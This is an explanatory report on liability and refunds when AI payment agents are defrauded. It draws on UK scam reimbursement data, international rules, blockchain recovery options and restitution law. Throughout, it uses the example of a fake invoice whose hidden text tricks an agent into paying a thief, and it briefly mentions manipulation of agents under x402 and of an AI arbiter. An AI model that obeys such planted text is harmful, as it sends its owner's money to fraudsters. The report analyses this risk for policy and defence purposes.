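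In November the FCA published guidance for firms, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Firms should also work out how to recognize an agent and what its customer has allowed it to do. A bank that follows this advice may refuse agents' payments, or accept them only within limits it can check.

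The guidance may matter more to agent providers. A company whose agent provides payment services may need the FCA's authorization, and it cannot avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. If it has to become a payment initiation provider, it must not change the payee and may have to compensate the bank for an unauthorized payment.

Question 15 mentions unauthorized payments but not the scam scheme. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the PSR planned a formal consultation on that scheme for December 2026, partly because the scheme does not cover some scam losses. Which rules are amended would affect who pays. If the PSR extended its definition to cover deceived agents, the two banks would share the £900 loss and the customer could lose up to £100 of it. If the government instead made clear that advance consent does not cover a payment a fraudster has redirected, the customer's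 bank would normally have to refund the full £900.

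## What has reimbursing scam victims achieved, and at what cost?

There appear to be no published figures on refunds for payments by manipulated AI agents. The closest evidence comes from scams that deceived people. The UK has especially detailed data because its banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since October 2024. In the scheme's first year, victims got back a larger share of their losses, and losses fell for the types of scam that victims notice quickly. It is less clear how much of that fall the scheme caused.

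### How much victims get back

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), banks returned £316 million to victims of scams over Faster Payments between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified for a refund. They closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

The 88% leaves out claims that banks rejected entirely. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which about 301,500 qualified, so nearly a third did not. Some of the rejected claims involved payments the scheme doesn't cover, such as transfers to a cryptocurrency exchange.

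Other measures cover more of the losses and show lower refund rates. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, counts confirmed scams whether or not they qualified for reimbursement. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, also includes international payments and larger businesses.

| Source and period | Share of losses refunded | Losses counted |
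|---|---|---|
| PSR, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Claims that qualified at least in part |
| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | 65% | Confirmed scams over Faster Payments |
| UK Finance, 2025 | 61% | All reported APP fraud, including business and international payments |

Frontier's measure is the most useful for judging the scheme because it allows comparison with earlier years. On this measure, banks refunded 54% of losses before the scheme. The rate rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had already signed a voluntary refund code, and from 16% to 35% at the others. Refund rates still varied widely across firms, from 21% to 94%, although differences in how firms record claims explain some of the gap.

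Banks get little of the money back from fraudsters. According to Frontier, the sending banks recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so most refunds compensate the victim without reversing the payment.

### Why banks refuse claims

Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier Economics found that one firm refused 28% of claims by value on this ground, while most larger firms refused less than 1% or none. Customers' most common failing was not answering the bank's questions. A customer whose agent was deceived could struggle to answer them, because the customer may not know what the agent read or why it paid.

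Banks can also reject a claim as a civil dispute, meaning a disagreement with a seller about goods or services. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value for this reason, while others rejected 2% or less. Frontier's interviewees described many borderline cases. If a planted review led an agent to buy a poor dishwasher by bank transfer, the bank could easily reject the claim as a civil dispute.

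### Did the scheme reduce fraud?

Frontier estimates that the value of APP scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116.

UK Finance, by contrast, recorded £576.4 million of APP losses in 2025, up 19% on the year before. Much of the difference arises because Frontier assigns a scam to the month of the payment, whereas UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the scheme began.

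Frontier's value figures include only scams that victims reported within six months, so that periods can be compared fairly. UK Finance (2026) objects that this misses much investment and romance fraud, which is increasing. The objection is sound, but it matters less for a fake invoice, because the real supplier will probably ask for its money within weeks. When Frontier left out investment scams and used claim dates, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

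Frontier's data end in September 2025, and newer figures are less encouraging. UK Finance recorded 138,345 APP cases in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice when the goods fail to arrive, so slow reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The PSR's narrower count looks steadier, with about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025.

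Nobody can tell from these figures exactly how much fraud the scheme prevented, because it began for all banks at once, leaving no comparable group without it. Other protections also changed at about the same time. A law that took effect on October 30, 2024, let banks hold suspicious payments for longer, and more firms had to start using Confirmation of Payee.

The best evidence that the scheme helped comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to the payments they handled, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve. Firms that had become newly liable also described larger changes to their fraud controls. One firm called the scheme "the main driver behind the investment", which included new detection models and holds on risky payments.

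We would expect this if liability makes banks try harder to stop fraud. However, firms with very high fraud rates had the most room to improve and might have done so anyway. Unusually high rates also tend to fall back toward the average. But fraud might have grown without the scheme, in which case a comparison with 2023 understates the scheme's effect.

### What the scheme cost

Frontier estimates that payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rules. Total refunds stayed about the same, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

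This calculation doesn't count refunds as a benefit to society, because a refund moves a loss from the customer to the banks. It also leaves out the distress that victims avoid when a scam fails.

Some fraudsters may have moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from personal payments to accounts abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already increasing before the scheme began.

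Frontier also allows for another £18 million of prevented fraud among scams that victims had not yet reported. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million increase in international scams, its benefit would be 73 + 18 − 39 = £52 million a year. It costs £44 million to £56 million, so the result would be between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the scheme was probably worth its cost, because fraud would have grown without it. That is plausible, but the measured gains are too small to confirm it.

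### Do refunds make customers careless?

The usual objection to refunds is moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for a loss. The PSR sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious. In the first quarter of 2026, banks rejected only about 2% of claims for lack of care by the customer.

The rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, though. Some banks told Frontier that the legal standard is so hard to meet that they almost never use it. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that refunds have caused much carelessness so far, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scheme. People could still become more careless if awareness grows.

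A refund scheme can also attract people who claim for scams that never happened. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, although a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a US survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double the share a year earlier. That figure covers more than scam refunds, so it is weak evidence of the British scheme's effects.

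The British evidence therefore gives little support to the fear that refunds quickly make customers reckless. It does not rule out a slower effect, or one that appears only when customers know they are protected.

### Should receiving banks and online platforms pay?

Since October 2024, the bank that receives the stolen money has had to pay half of the refund. It generally paid nothing before, so the change gave it a new reason to stop fraud. Before the change, the firms that received the most scam money relative to their payments had rates 25 to 40 times those of the firms that received the least. Incoming fraud then fell most at the firms with the highest rates, which is a good argument for making receiving banks contribute.

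Receiving banks have some reasonable complaints. The customer's bank decides the claim, and some smaller firms say larger banks are reluctant to investigate low-value cases before paying. Refunds can also be expensive for a small firm. One firm's annual refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue. Some firms that reach Faster Payments through another bank argue the scheme doesn't apply to them.

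Banks also argue that they are paying for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance traced 66% of APP cases in 2025 to online platforms and 17% to telecommunications. It wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Which? (2026), a consumer group with no obvious interest in reducing banks' bills, also blames companies such as Meta for allowing scams on their platforms.

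Scams that began online made up a smaller share of losses than of cases. They accounted for 32% of losses, compared with 28% for scams that began through telecommunications. These figures don't measure how many scams a platform could have stopped at a reasonable cost. A platform that keeps running an advertisement after a warning has a much weaker excuse than one that carried a private message it had no reason to suspect. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

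A contribution from social networks would do little about the $900 invoice, because it arrived by email. In UK Finance's data, email was the source of only 1% of APP cases but 7% of losses, so the average loss in cases that began by email was unusually large.

### What other countries do

The European Union chose a narrower refund than the UK. Negotiators agreed on the main terms of a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and its rules will apply only after a transition period. If a fraudster pretends to be the customer's bank and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the bank will have to refund it in full, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. A person who pays a fake supplier has no such automatic right, though a bank that lacked adequate fraud controls can be liable. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed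 to remove it may have to compensate banks for refunds.

When negotiators reached the deal, the European Parliament also said that a payment is unauthorized if a fraudster initiates or alters it. A customer could argue that the fraudster altered the agent's payment by using hidden text to change the account number. The bank could reply that nobody changed the order after the agent sent it. If the fraudster made the hidden text look like a message from the bank, the right to a refund for bank impersonation might still not apply, because the fraudster would have deceived the agent and not the customer.

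The Payments Association (2026) cites European authorities' figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent credit transfers and €2.2 billion in resulting losses. In Ireland, more than 10% of people reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, assigns certain losses in a fixed order. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The banks' duties include sending alerts about payments and giving customers a way to block their accounts at any hour. Telecoms companies must filter text messages for known malicious links.

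This order makes responsibility easier to determine, but the framework covers only some phishing scams. In a typical case, the customer enters login details on a fake website and a thief uses them. An agent that pays the wrong account doesn't fit that description. An agent that types the customer's login into a fake bank page comes closer, although the customer still hasn't been deceived. The order doesn't include the agent provider, so the customer would bear the loss if the bank and the telecoms company had done everything required of them.

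Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires companies in sectors the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government planned to start with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms. The most serious breaches can bring penalties of more than A$50 million. Customers can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

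The Australian approach can hold responsible the companies that carry the fraudster's messages, which the British refund scheme leaves out. Its weakness for the customer is that someone must show what a company failed to do, which could cost more than $900, especially if several companies blame one another. The law also describes scams as attempts to engage a consumer by deception, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a message that only an agent reads.

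In the United States, Regulation E generally doesn't cover transfers that scam victims send themselves. The dispute there has centered on Zelle and its operator, Early Warning Services, which large banks own. In December 2024 the CFPB sued the company and three of its owners, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. It alleged that their customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years and that the companies had failed to protect them. The agency dropped the case in March 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again.

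New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services, which operates Zelle, in August 2025. The suit alleges that Zelle's design lacked basic safeguards and that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion from its users between 2017 and 2023. The company denies responsibility. Neither the dropped federal case nor the filing of this suit establishes that the company owes a refund to someone whose agent paid a thief. New York's focus on design could still matter for agent payments, because failing to block a known fraudster's account is the same failure whether a person or an agent sends the money.

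Some American victims get their money back. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher than for victims who reported elsewhere. Reporting to a bank may not have caused the whole difference, since victims who paid by card, for example, may be both more likely to call their bank and more likely to get a refund.

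### Which findings apply to AI agents?

The evidence on receiving banks applies best to scams on AI agents, because a fraudster who tricks an agent into making a bank transfer still needs an account to receive the money. The receiving bank can look for a new account that suddenly collects payments from strangers, without knowing whether people or agents sent them.

Measures aimed at the payer carry over less well to AI agents, since an agent may ignore a warning that its owner never sees. Phone calls may be an exception. British banks call some customers to try to talk them out of paying a scammer. Calling the owner could work very well when an agent is about to make such a payment, because the owner has not heard the scammer's story.

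When an AI agent pays an invoice the customer never saw, a promised refund can't have made the customer check it less carefully. The refund could still affect earlier choices, such as using a cheap agent with poor security, setting a high spending limit or ignoring bank statements. Britain's £100 excess might discourage some of this carelessness, but it puts no pressure on the agent provider, which may be able to do more about prompt injection than the customer can. The British data cannot show how providers would respond to liability, because the scheme doesn't make them pay.

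Losses could also arrive much more suddenly, because one invoice can fool many agents at once. If 3,000 agents paid the fake £900 invoice, the loss would be £2.7 million, perhaps within an hour. That is more than three days of refunds at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, when British banks reimbursed £72.6 million under the scheme, or about £0.8 million a day. If all the money went to accounts at one small payment firm and the scheme covered deceived agents, the firm's half of the reimbursement would be about £1.35 million before any excess.

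Banks could notice thousands of identical payments more easily than thousands of unrelated scams, but this would help only if they spotted the pattern before the money moved on. A fraudster could spread the payments over many accounts to avoid detection. The growth in international and cryptocurrency scams suggests that fraudsters might also direct payments abroad or into cryptocurrency, since hidden text can give a foreign account number or a blockchain address as easily as a British account number.

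## Can money sent over a blockchain be recovered?

The hidden text in the $900 invoice could also give the agent a blockchain address to pay. Blockchains have no refund procedure, so the customer would depend on someone choosing to step in. The company that issued the digital money can sometimes freeze it, and the people who run a blockchain have occasionally taken stolen money back. But the best-known interventions followed thefts of many millions of dollars. Customers have a better chance of recovering $900 if their wallet delays payments.

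### Why there is no refund

Money on a blockchain belongs to an address, which works like an account number. To send money, the owner's software signs the transfer with a private key, a number that only the owner should have. Computers called validators check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. If both are true, they add the transfer to the ledger, and it becomes final within seconds or minutes, depending on the blockchain.

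Validators do not consider why the owner signed. They have no contract with the payer and usually don't know who the payee is, and there is no customer service to handle disputes. This benefits honest sellers, who can ship goods to a stranger without worrying about a chargeback three months later.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a wallet's owner meant to send the money. In October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. According to Reuters' *World's biggest crypto heist* (2026), they were able to order Binance's own wallets to send them the money. The blockchains processed these transfers like any other withdrawal. An AI agent tricked by hidden text also signs with the right key, so validators have no reason to reject its payment.

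### How an agent pays under x402

Agents that pay over a blockchain often use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for web resources with stablecoins. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that programmers had hardly used before. *Hardening x402* (2026) cites an estimate that x402 was processing payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026, and notes that it requires no human approval.

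*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the payment in three steps. The agent requests something from a server. The server replies with the 402 code and its payment terms. The agent then repeats the request and attaches a signed payment, which a company called a facilitator checks and submits to the blockchain.

Suppose the fake invoice contains a payment link. The agent opens it, and the thief's server requests $900 in USDC. The amount is under the customer's $1,000 limit, so the agent signs a message stating the payer, payee, amount and expiry time. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, and the USDC program moves $900 from the customer's address to the thief's. Most x402 payments are much smaller, often for a single data request, but the steps are the same.

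The facilitator checks whether a payment is valid but, unlike a card issuer or acquirer, has no chargeback procedure to apply afterward. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports that the agent cannot verify whether the facilitator is working correctly, and that attackers can steer agents toward malicious sellers before payment begins.

x402 also takes the money before the server delivers anything. *A402* (2026) proposes a system that completes the payment only if the seller delivers the result. This would protect an agent from a seller who takes the money and sends nothing. It would do less against the invoice fraudster, who could deliver a worthless file that matches the request.

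The payer can cancel a signed USDC payment that nobody has submitted yet, but under x402 there are usually only a few seconds to do so. Once the $900 arrives, the thief can swap it for ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, through a decentralized exchange (a program that trades tokens from a shared pool). The customer's USDC is then in a pool that belongs to other traders, and the thief holds a currency that no company issued. The thief can also split the ether among new addresses or move it to another blockchain. After stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, thieves spread the money across thousands of addresses on several blockchains, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

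### Can the issuer freeze the money?

A stablecoin issuer controls the program that records who owns its tokens. The program for Tether's stablecoin, USDT, includes a blacklist on the main blockchains where people use it, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by AMLBot, a company that sells blockchain tracing tools. Once several Tether signatories approve freezing an address, that address can no longer send its USDT. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones, which could go to the victim. Its terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether thinks it prudent.

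CryptoPotato's *Tether Blacklists 7,268 Wallets vs. Circle’s 372* reports, using AMLBot's data, that Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze $109 million at 372. Circle has generally waited for a legal order, which probably explains much of the difference. The average address that Tether blacklisted held about $450,000. These figures suggest that issuers mostly freeze large sums, but they don't show how many people who lost small amounts asked for a freeze and failed to get one.

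Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen tokens quickly. After the Binance theft, Tether froze $971 million in USDT about 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later (Novaknown, *Binance's $6.36bn Hack*, 2026). Tether later raised its total to nearly $1.57 billion (Reuters, *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest*, 2026). White's *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (2026) gives early estimates of $1.768 billion in stolen USDT and $823 million in stolen USDC. By these figures, Tether froze about 89% of the stolen USDT and Circle nearly all of the stolen USDC. The thief still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer could freeze.

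A small theft may be harder to stop than a large one. A thief can swap $900 in a minute with little effect on the price, but swapping hundreds of millions of dollars quickly is difficult because it would use up the exchanges' pools and drive the price down. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, reports that some criminals monitor the approvals that Tether's signatories submit to freeze funds, so that they can move their money before the freeze takes effect.

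Freezing tokens also doesn't repay the victim by itself. BlockSec counted $1.26 billion in USDT that Tether froze in 2025. Tether destroyed about $698 million of it, but destroying a thief's tokens repays the victim only if Tether issues replacements. In November 2026, the US government was seeking about $1.1 billion in USDC linked to the Binance theft, and Marquez (2026) reported in *Binance Hack* that recovering the frozen money was complicated.

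### What the GENIUS Act requires

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey a "lawful order" and will obey it. The order can require the issuer to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to block their transfer. A court or an authorized federal agency must issue the order under federal law. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also have procedures to block or freeze transactions that violate federal or state law.

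The GENIUS Act bars US platforms from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey lawful orders. The Treasury has proposed rules to implement this, and is considering whether platforms should check that a token's program includes functions to seize, freeze and burn tokens (O'Donoghue, *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*). The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has finished its main rules on reserves and redemption for the issuers it oversees. It will issue its rules on money laundering and sanctions separately (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)).

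The Act ensures that issuers can freeze tokens, but a customer's complaint is not a lawful order. A court order would normally cost far more than $900. The customer's chances improve if the same invoice fooled thousands of agents, because prosecutors might then seek an order covering all the stolen money.

The Act also requires issuers to publish clear procedures for redeeming tokens for dollars. This doesn't help the customer either, because only a token's current holder can redeem it, and that may be the thief.

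### When a whole blockchain intervenes

If the thief has swapped the stablecoins for ether, only the people who run the blockchain can take the money back. They have done so after a few very large thefts.

In June 2016, an attacker exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July, most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could claim refunds. A minority objected and kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, without the reversal, is still in use as Ethereum Classic.

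In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved around $60 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators then refused to process transactions from the thief's addresses, trapping the remaining $160 million or so. A few days later, validators and token holders voted for an upgrade that moved the trapped money to a jointly controlled wallet without the thief's signature.

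Both interventions broke the rule that only the owner's key can move money. Ethereum's took about five weeks and split the blockchain, while Sui's validators blocked the thief within hours and avoided a lasting split. They could agree more easily because there were only a little over 100 of them. But a group that small could also block an honest user's money, by mistake or under government pressure.

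Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. About four hours after the Binance theft began, the council temporarily changed one of the network's programs and moved 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, from addresses linked to the theft to a frozen address. Returning the money to Binance requires a vote of ARB holders. Binance expected the process to take about 49 days and promised unlimited compensation to the people involved if the transfer led to legal claims against them, according to the Taiwanese news report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (品傳媒, 2026). In December, votes in favor reached 160.6 million ARB, above the required minimum of 150 million (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)).

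The frozen ether alone was worth about $18 million at the time. Nobody will organize a seven-week vote over one $900 invoice.

### Tokens that allow reversals

A token's program could include a refund procedure for payments of any size. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) presents a design and prototype of one for ERC-20, the standard format for tokens on Ethereum. The major stablecoins have not adopted it.

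An ERC-20R token gives each address two balances. New money goes into a reversible balance. After a dispute window, for example four days, it moves to a balance that nobody can reverse. The program checks the date, so even dishonest judges cannot undo a payment after its window has closed.

A customer who notices the fake invoice in time posts a request to freeze the $900, along with a deposit and evidence that the transfer was unauthorized. The program picks perhaps 12 judges at random from a large pool, and they decide within a day or two whether to freeze the money. If they refuse, the customer loses the deposit. If they agree, both sides submit evidence for a trial that could last weeks or months. The judges then either return the money to the customer or release it to whoever held it. If they release it, the deposit can compensate that person.

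By the time of the freeze, the thief will probably have moved the money. The program therefore follows it from address to address. At each address it calculates

amount frozen = the smaller of the amount owed and the reversible balance available.

Any remaining amount passes to the addresses that received money from this one after the theft, starting with the most recent transfer. The calculation excludes tokens that someone has already destroyed, for example by redeeming them for dollars.

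Suppose the thief sends $400 of the $900 to address A and then $300 to address B. A sends $300 on to address C. Nobody has any other reversible money.

| Address | Amount owed | Available | Frozen | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | $900 | $200 | $200 | $300 to B, $400 to A |
| B | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| A | $400 | $100 | $100 | $300 to C |
| C | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The freezes add up to $900. Wang and colleagues argue that the method always freezes exactly the stolen amount, provided nobody has destroyed any of the tokens and no earlier freeze affects them. All the freezes happen in a single transaction, so the thief cannot move money between them.

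A token with a dispute window is a good answer to the worry that thieves can move money faster than it can be frozen, because splitting the money no longer puts it out of reach. The thief would have to swap it for an ordinary token, and a careful exchange would wait until the window had passed before making the swap. An exchange that didn't wait would risk losing its own money.

ERC-20R would still work poorly for the invoice fraud. The customer may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks for payment, weeks after a four-day window has closed. The judges would also have to decide whether a payment by the customer's own agent was unauthorized, a question that also divides lawyers under Regulation E. Paying each of the 12 judges $20 would cost $240, more than a quarter of the amount in dispute.

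### What honest users would lose

Anyone who is paid in reversible tokens could lose the money later. Suppose the thief buys a $400 phone with the stolen tokens, and the shop ships it the same day. The shop could then lose the $400 to the freeze. It can protect itself by accepting only tokens from the payer's non-reversible balance, or by waiting four days before it ships, but buyers who expect quick delivery won't like the wait.

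Stolen money can also mix with legitimate money. Suppose a shop receives $400 from a thief and $400 from an honest customer, then pays $400 to each of two suppliers. The program would freeze the money of whichever supplier the shop paid last, although that supplier did nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that no answer is correct, because nobody can say which tokens went where. They also show that dividing the loss evenly can freeze too little to repay the victim.

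Because of this risk, a newly received token might sell for less than an older one. The discount could be small. If one payment in 1,000 is reversed and a seller could earn 5% a year on the money, then waiting four days for $900 costs about $0.90 in expected losses from reversals and $0.49 in lost interest. But thieves would be especially eager to sell new tokens, so a cautious buyer would demand a larger discount. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023) explores a pool that would exchange new reversible tokens for ordinary ones for a fee. Wang and colleagues expect the delays to shrink if more tokens become reversible, because an exchange can swap two reversible tokens immediately. If somebody later reverses one side of the trade, the exchange can ask to reverse the other.

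Judges could also make mistakes or take bribes. The proposal would keep their identities secret until they have voted and pay them the same whichever way they vote, which makes bribery harder but not impossible. Wang and colleagues also suggest removing judges who often vote with a very small minority. This might discourage bad decisions, but it could also push judges to guess the popular answer. The proposal leaves an appeals process for future work.

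### Escrow and delayed withdrawals

Honest third parties face less risk if the money stays in one place until the dispute period ends. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) does this with an escrow contract, a program that holds a payment for a fixed period. Kaili Wang, who co-designed ERC-20R, helped develop the protocol.

The payer sends stablecoins to the contract and names the recipient and an address for refunds. The contract holds the money for a period set by an arbiter. If something goes wrong, the recipient can return the money, and if the recipient refuses, the arbiter can order a refund. When the period ends, the recipient can withdraw the money without anyone's permission. The arbiter can let the recipient withdraw early for a fee, but cannot send the money to an address of its own choosing.

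The arbiter can still cheat, for example by buying hiking boots through another address, keeping them and approving a refund. If the recipient has already withdrawn the money, the arbiter can issue a refund only by paying it and recording a debt against the recipient. Each payment also costs more in network fees, because it takes two transactions.

The main weakness of escrow for an agent is that a thief can get around it. The hidden text would give the agent an ordinary address, or an escrow contract whose arbiter works with the thief. It might also tell the agent to enter the thief's address for refunds. Escrow therefore protects the customer only if the wallet blocks the agent from paying any other way and fixes the arbiter and refund address in advance.

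Developers are building ways to refund agents' payments. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable stablecoin payments for goods and services that a seller delivers later, and another project, x402r, adds escrow to x402. In a sample application from Arc, an AI model examines a freelancer's work and decides whether to release or refund the money. This could make small disputes cheap to settle, but a dishonest freelancer could try to manipulate the model, just as the fraudster manipulated the agent.

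A customer can also delay payments without the recipient's cooperation. Reversecoin, a blockchain from 2015, put a waiting period between ordering a transfer and completing it, and gave each owner an offline key that could cancel the transfer or complete it at once. A proposal for Bitcoin described a vault with two or more keys and a 24-hour delay. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could steal the key or trick the owner into confirming a malicious payment. This is less of a problem if the agent never has the offline key, because hidden text could then make it order a payment but not speed it up. The owner would still have to check the account before the delay ended to cancel the payment.

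However, the payer should not be able to cancel too freely. An earlier design for a reversible token let the sender take money back for 30 days without giving a reason. A customer could receive finished work and then cancel the payment within that period. A vault avoids this problem if the seller starts work only after the payment has left the vault. An escrow contract avoids it by requiring the recipient or the arbiter to agree to a refund.

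### Do US and UK refund rules apply?

In the United States, Regulation E protects electronic transfers of "funds" from a consumer's account at a financial institution. If the customer keeps the private key on a laptop, no financial institution holds the account, so the regulation doesn't require anyone to refund the $900.

The law is less settled if a company holds the stablecoins for the customer. In *Rider v. Uphold HQ* (2023), a federal judge in New York accepted that cryptocurrency can count as funds under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Another New York decision that year rejected a claim because the customer had used the account for investment. That objection would be weaker for a wallet that an agent uses to pay household bills. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have brought many stablecoin accounts under Regulation E, but it withdrew the proposal in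 May. Even if the regulation applies, the company can argue, as a bank would, that the customer furnished access to the agent.

Buying the stablecoins with a credit card probably wouldn't help much, because the exchange delivered what the customer ordered, like the honest shop that sold gift cards to a manipulated agent.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations apply when a payment provider moves cash, money in an account or electronic money. Some stablecoins might legally be electronic money, but a customer who alone controls the wallet has no provider to claim from. The scam reimbursement scheme covers only Faster Payments and CHAPS, and only payments to an account the customer doesn't control. If a British customer moves £900 from a bank to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and the agent then sends it to a thief as stablecoins, the scheme would cover neither step.

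## Who can be sued if no payment rule gives a refund?

A customer who gets nothing under the payment rules can still sue under the general law of contract, restitution and negligence. The thief clearly owes the $900 but may be impossible to find, and the shop, the agent provider and the banks usually have good defenses. A household's most promising claim may be under British consumer law, against an agent provider that took too little care, but even that could cost more to prove than it is worth.

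The customer cannot sue the agent itself. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so it cannot own property and a court cannot order it to pay damages. A user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person has to be liable.

### Whoever received the money

The customer can sue the thief for fraud or for restitution, the return of money that the recipient has no right to keep. Restitution for a mistaken payment doesn't require proof that the recipient lied, so the customer can also seek it from someone who only lent the thief a bank account. That person has a defense if they changed their position so much in reliance on the payment that repayment would be unjust. Someone who passed the $900 on to the thief might try this defense, but courts generally deny it to people who had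 reason to suspect fraud.

The customer first needs the thief's name, and a bank may not reveal who owns an account without a court order. The thief may also have spent the money. Tracing lets a victim follow money into another account or into something the thief bought with it. But suppose the thief's account held $100 when the customer's $900 arrived, the balance then fell to $50, and another victim paid in $2,000 the next day. The customer can generally trace no more than $50 into that account, because the rest of the balance came from someone else. The thief still owes the other $850, but the customer has to compete for it with the thief's other creditors.

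The case is harder if the money goes to an honest person. Suppose the thief owes a landlord $900 in overdue rent and puts the landlord's account number in the hidden text. The landlord receives money for a real debt and knows nothing about the invoice.

The Second Circuit's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022) explains when a creditor can keep such a payment under New York law. Citibank handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. The bank meant to send the lenders some interest, but it misused its payment software and also sent them all the outstanding principal. Revlon was in such financial trouble that its loans were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value, so the lenders might never have recovered this money otherwise. When Citibank asked for it back, some lenders' managers returned about $385 million, but ten others refused to return about $500 million.

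New York normally requires people to return a mistaken payment. An exception called discharge for value lets a creditor keep money received in payment of a debt if the creditor made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake. Judge Park, in a separate opinion in *In re Citibank* (2022), called it a "narrow equitable defense". The trial court applied the exception and let the managers keep the money. The appeals court disagreed because the loan was not due for another three years and the circumstances were strange enough that a prudent investor would have asked about the payment. None of the managers had asked Citibank or Revlon.

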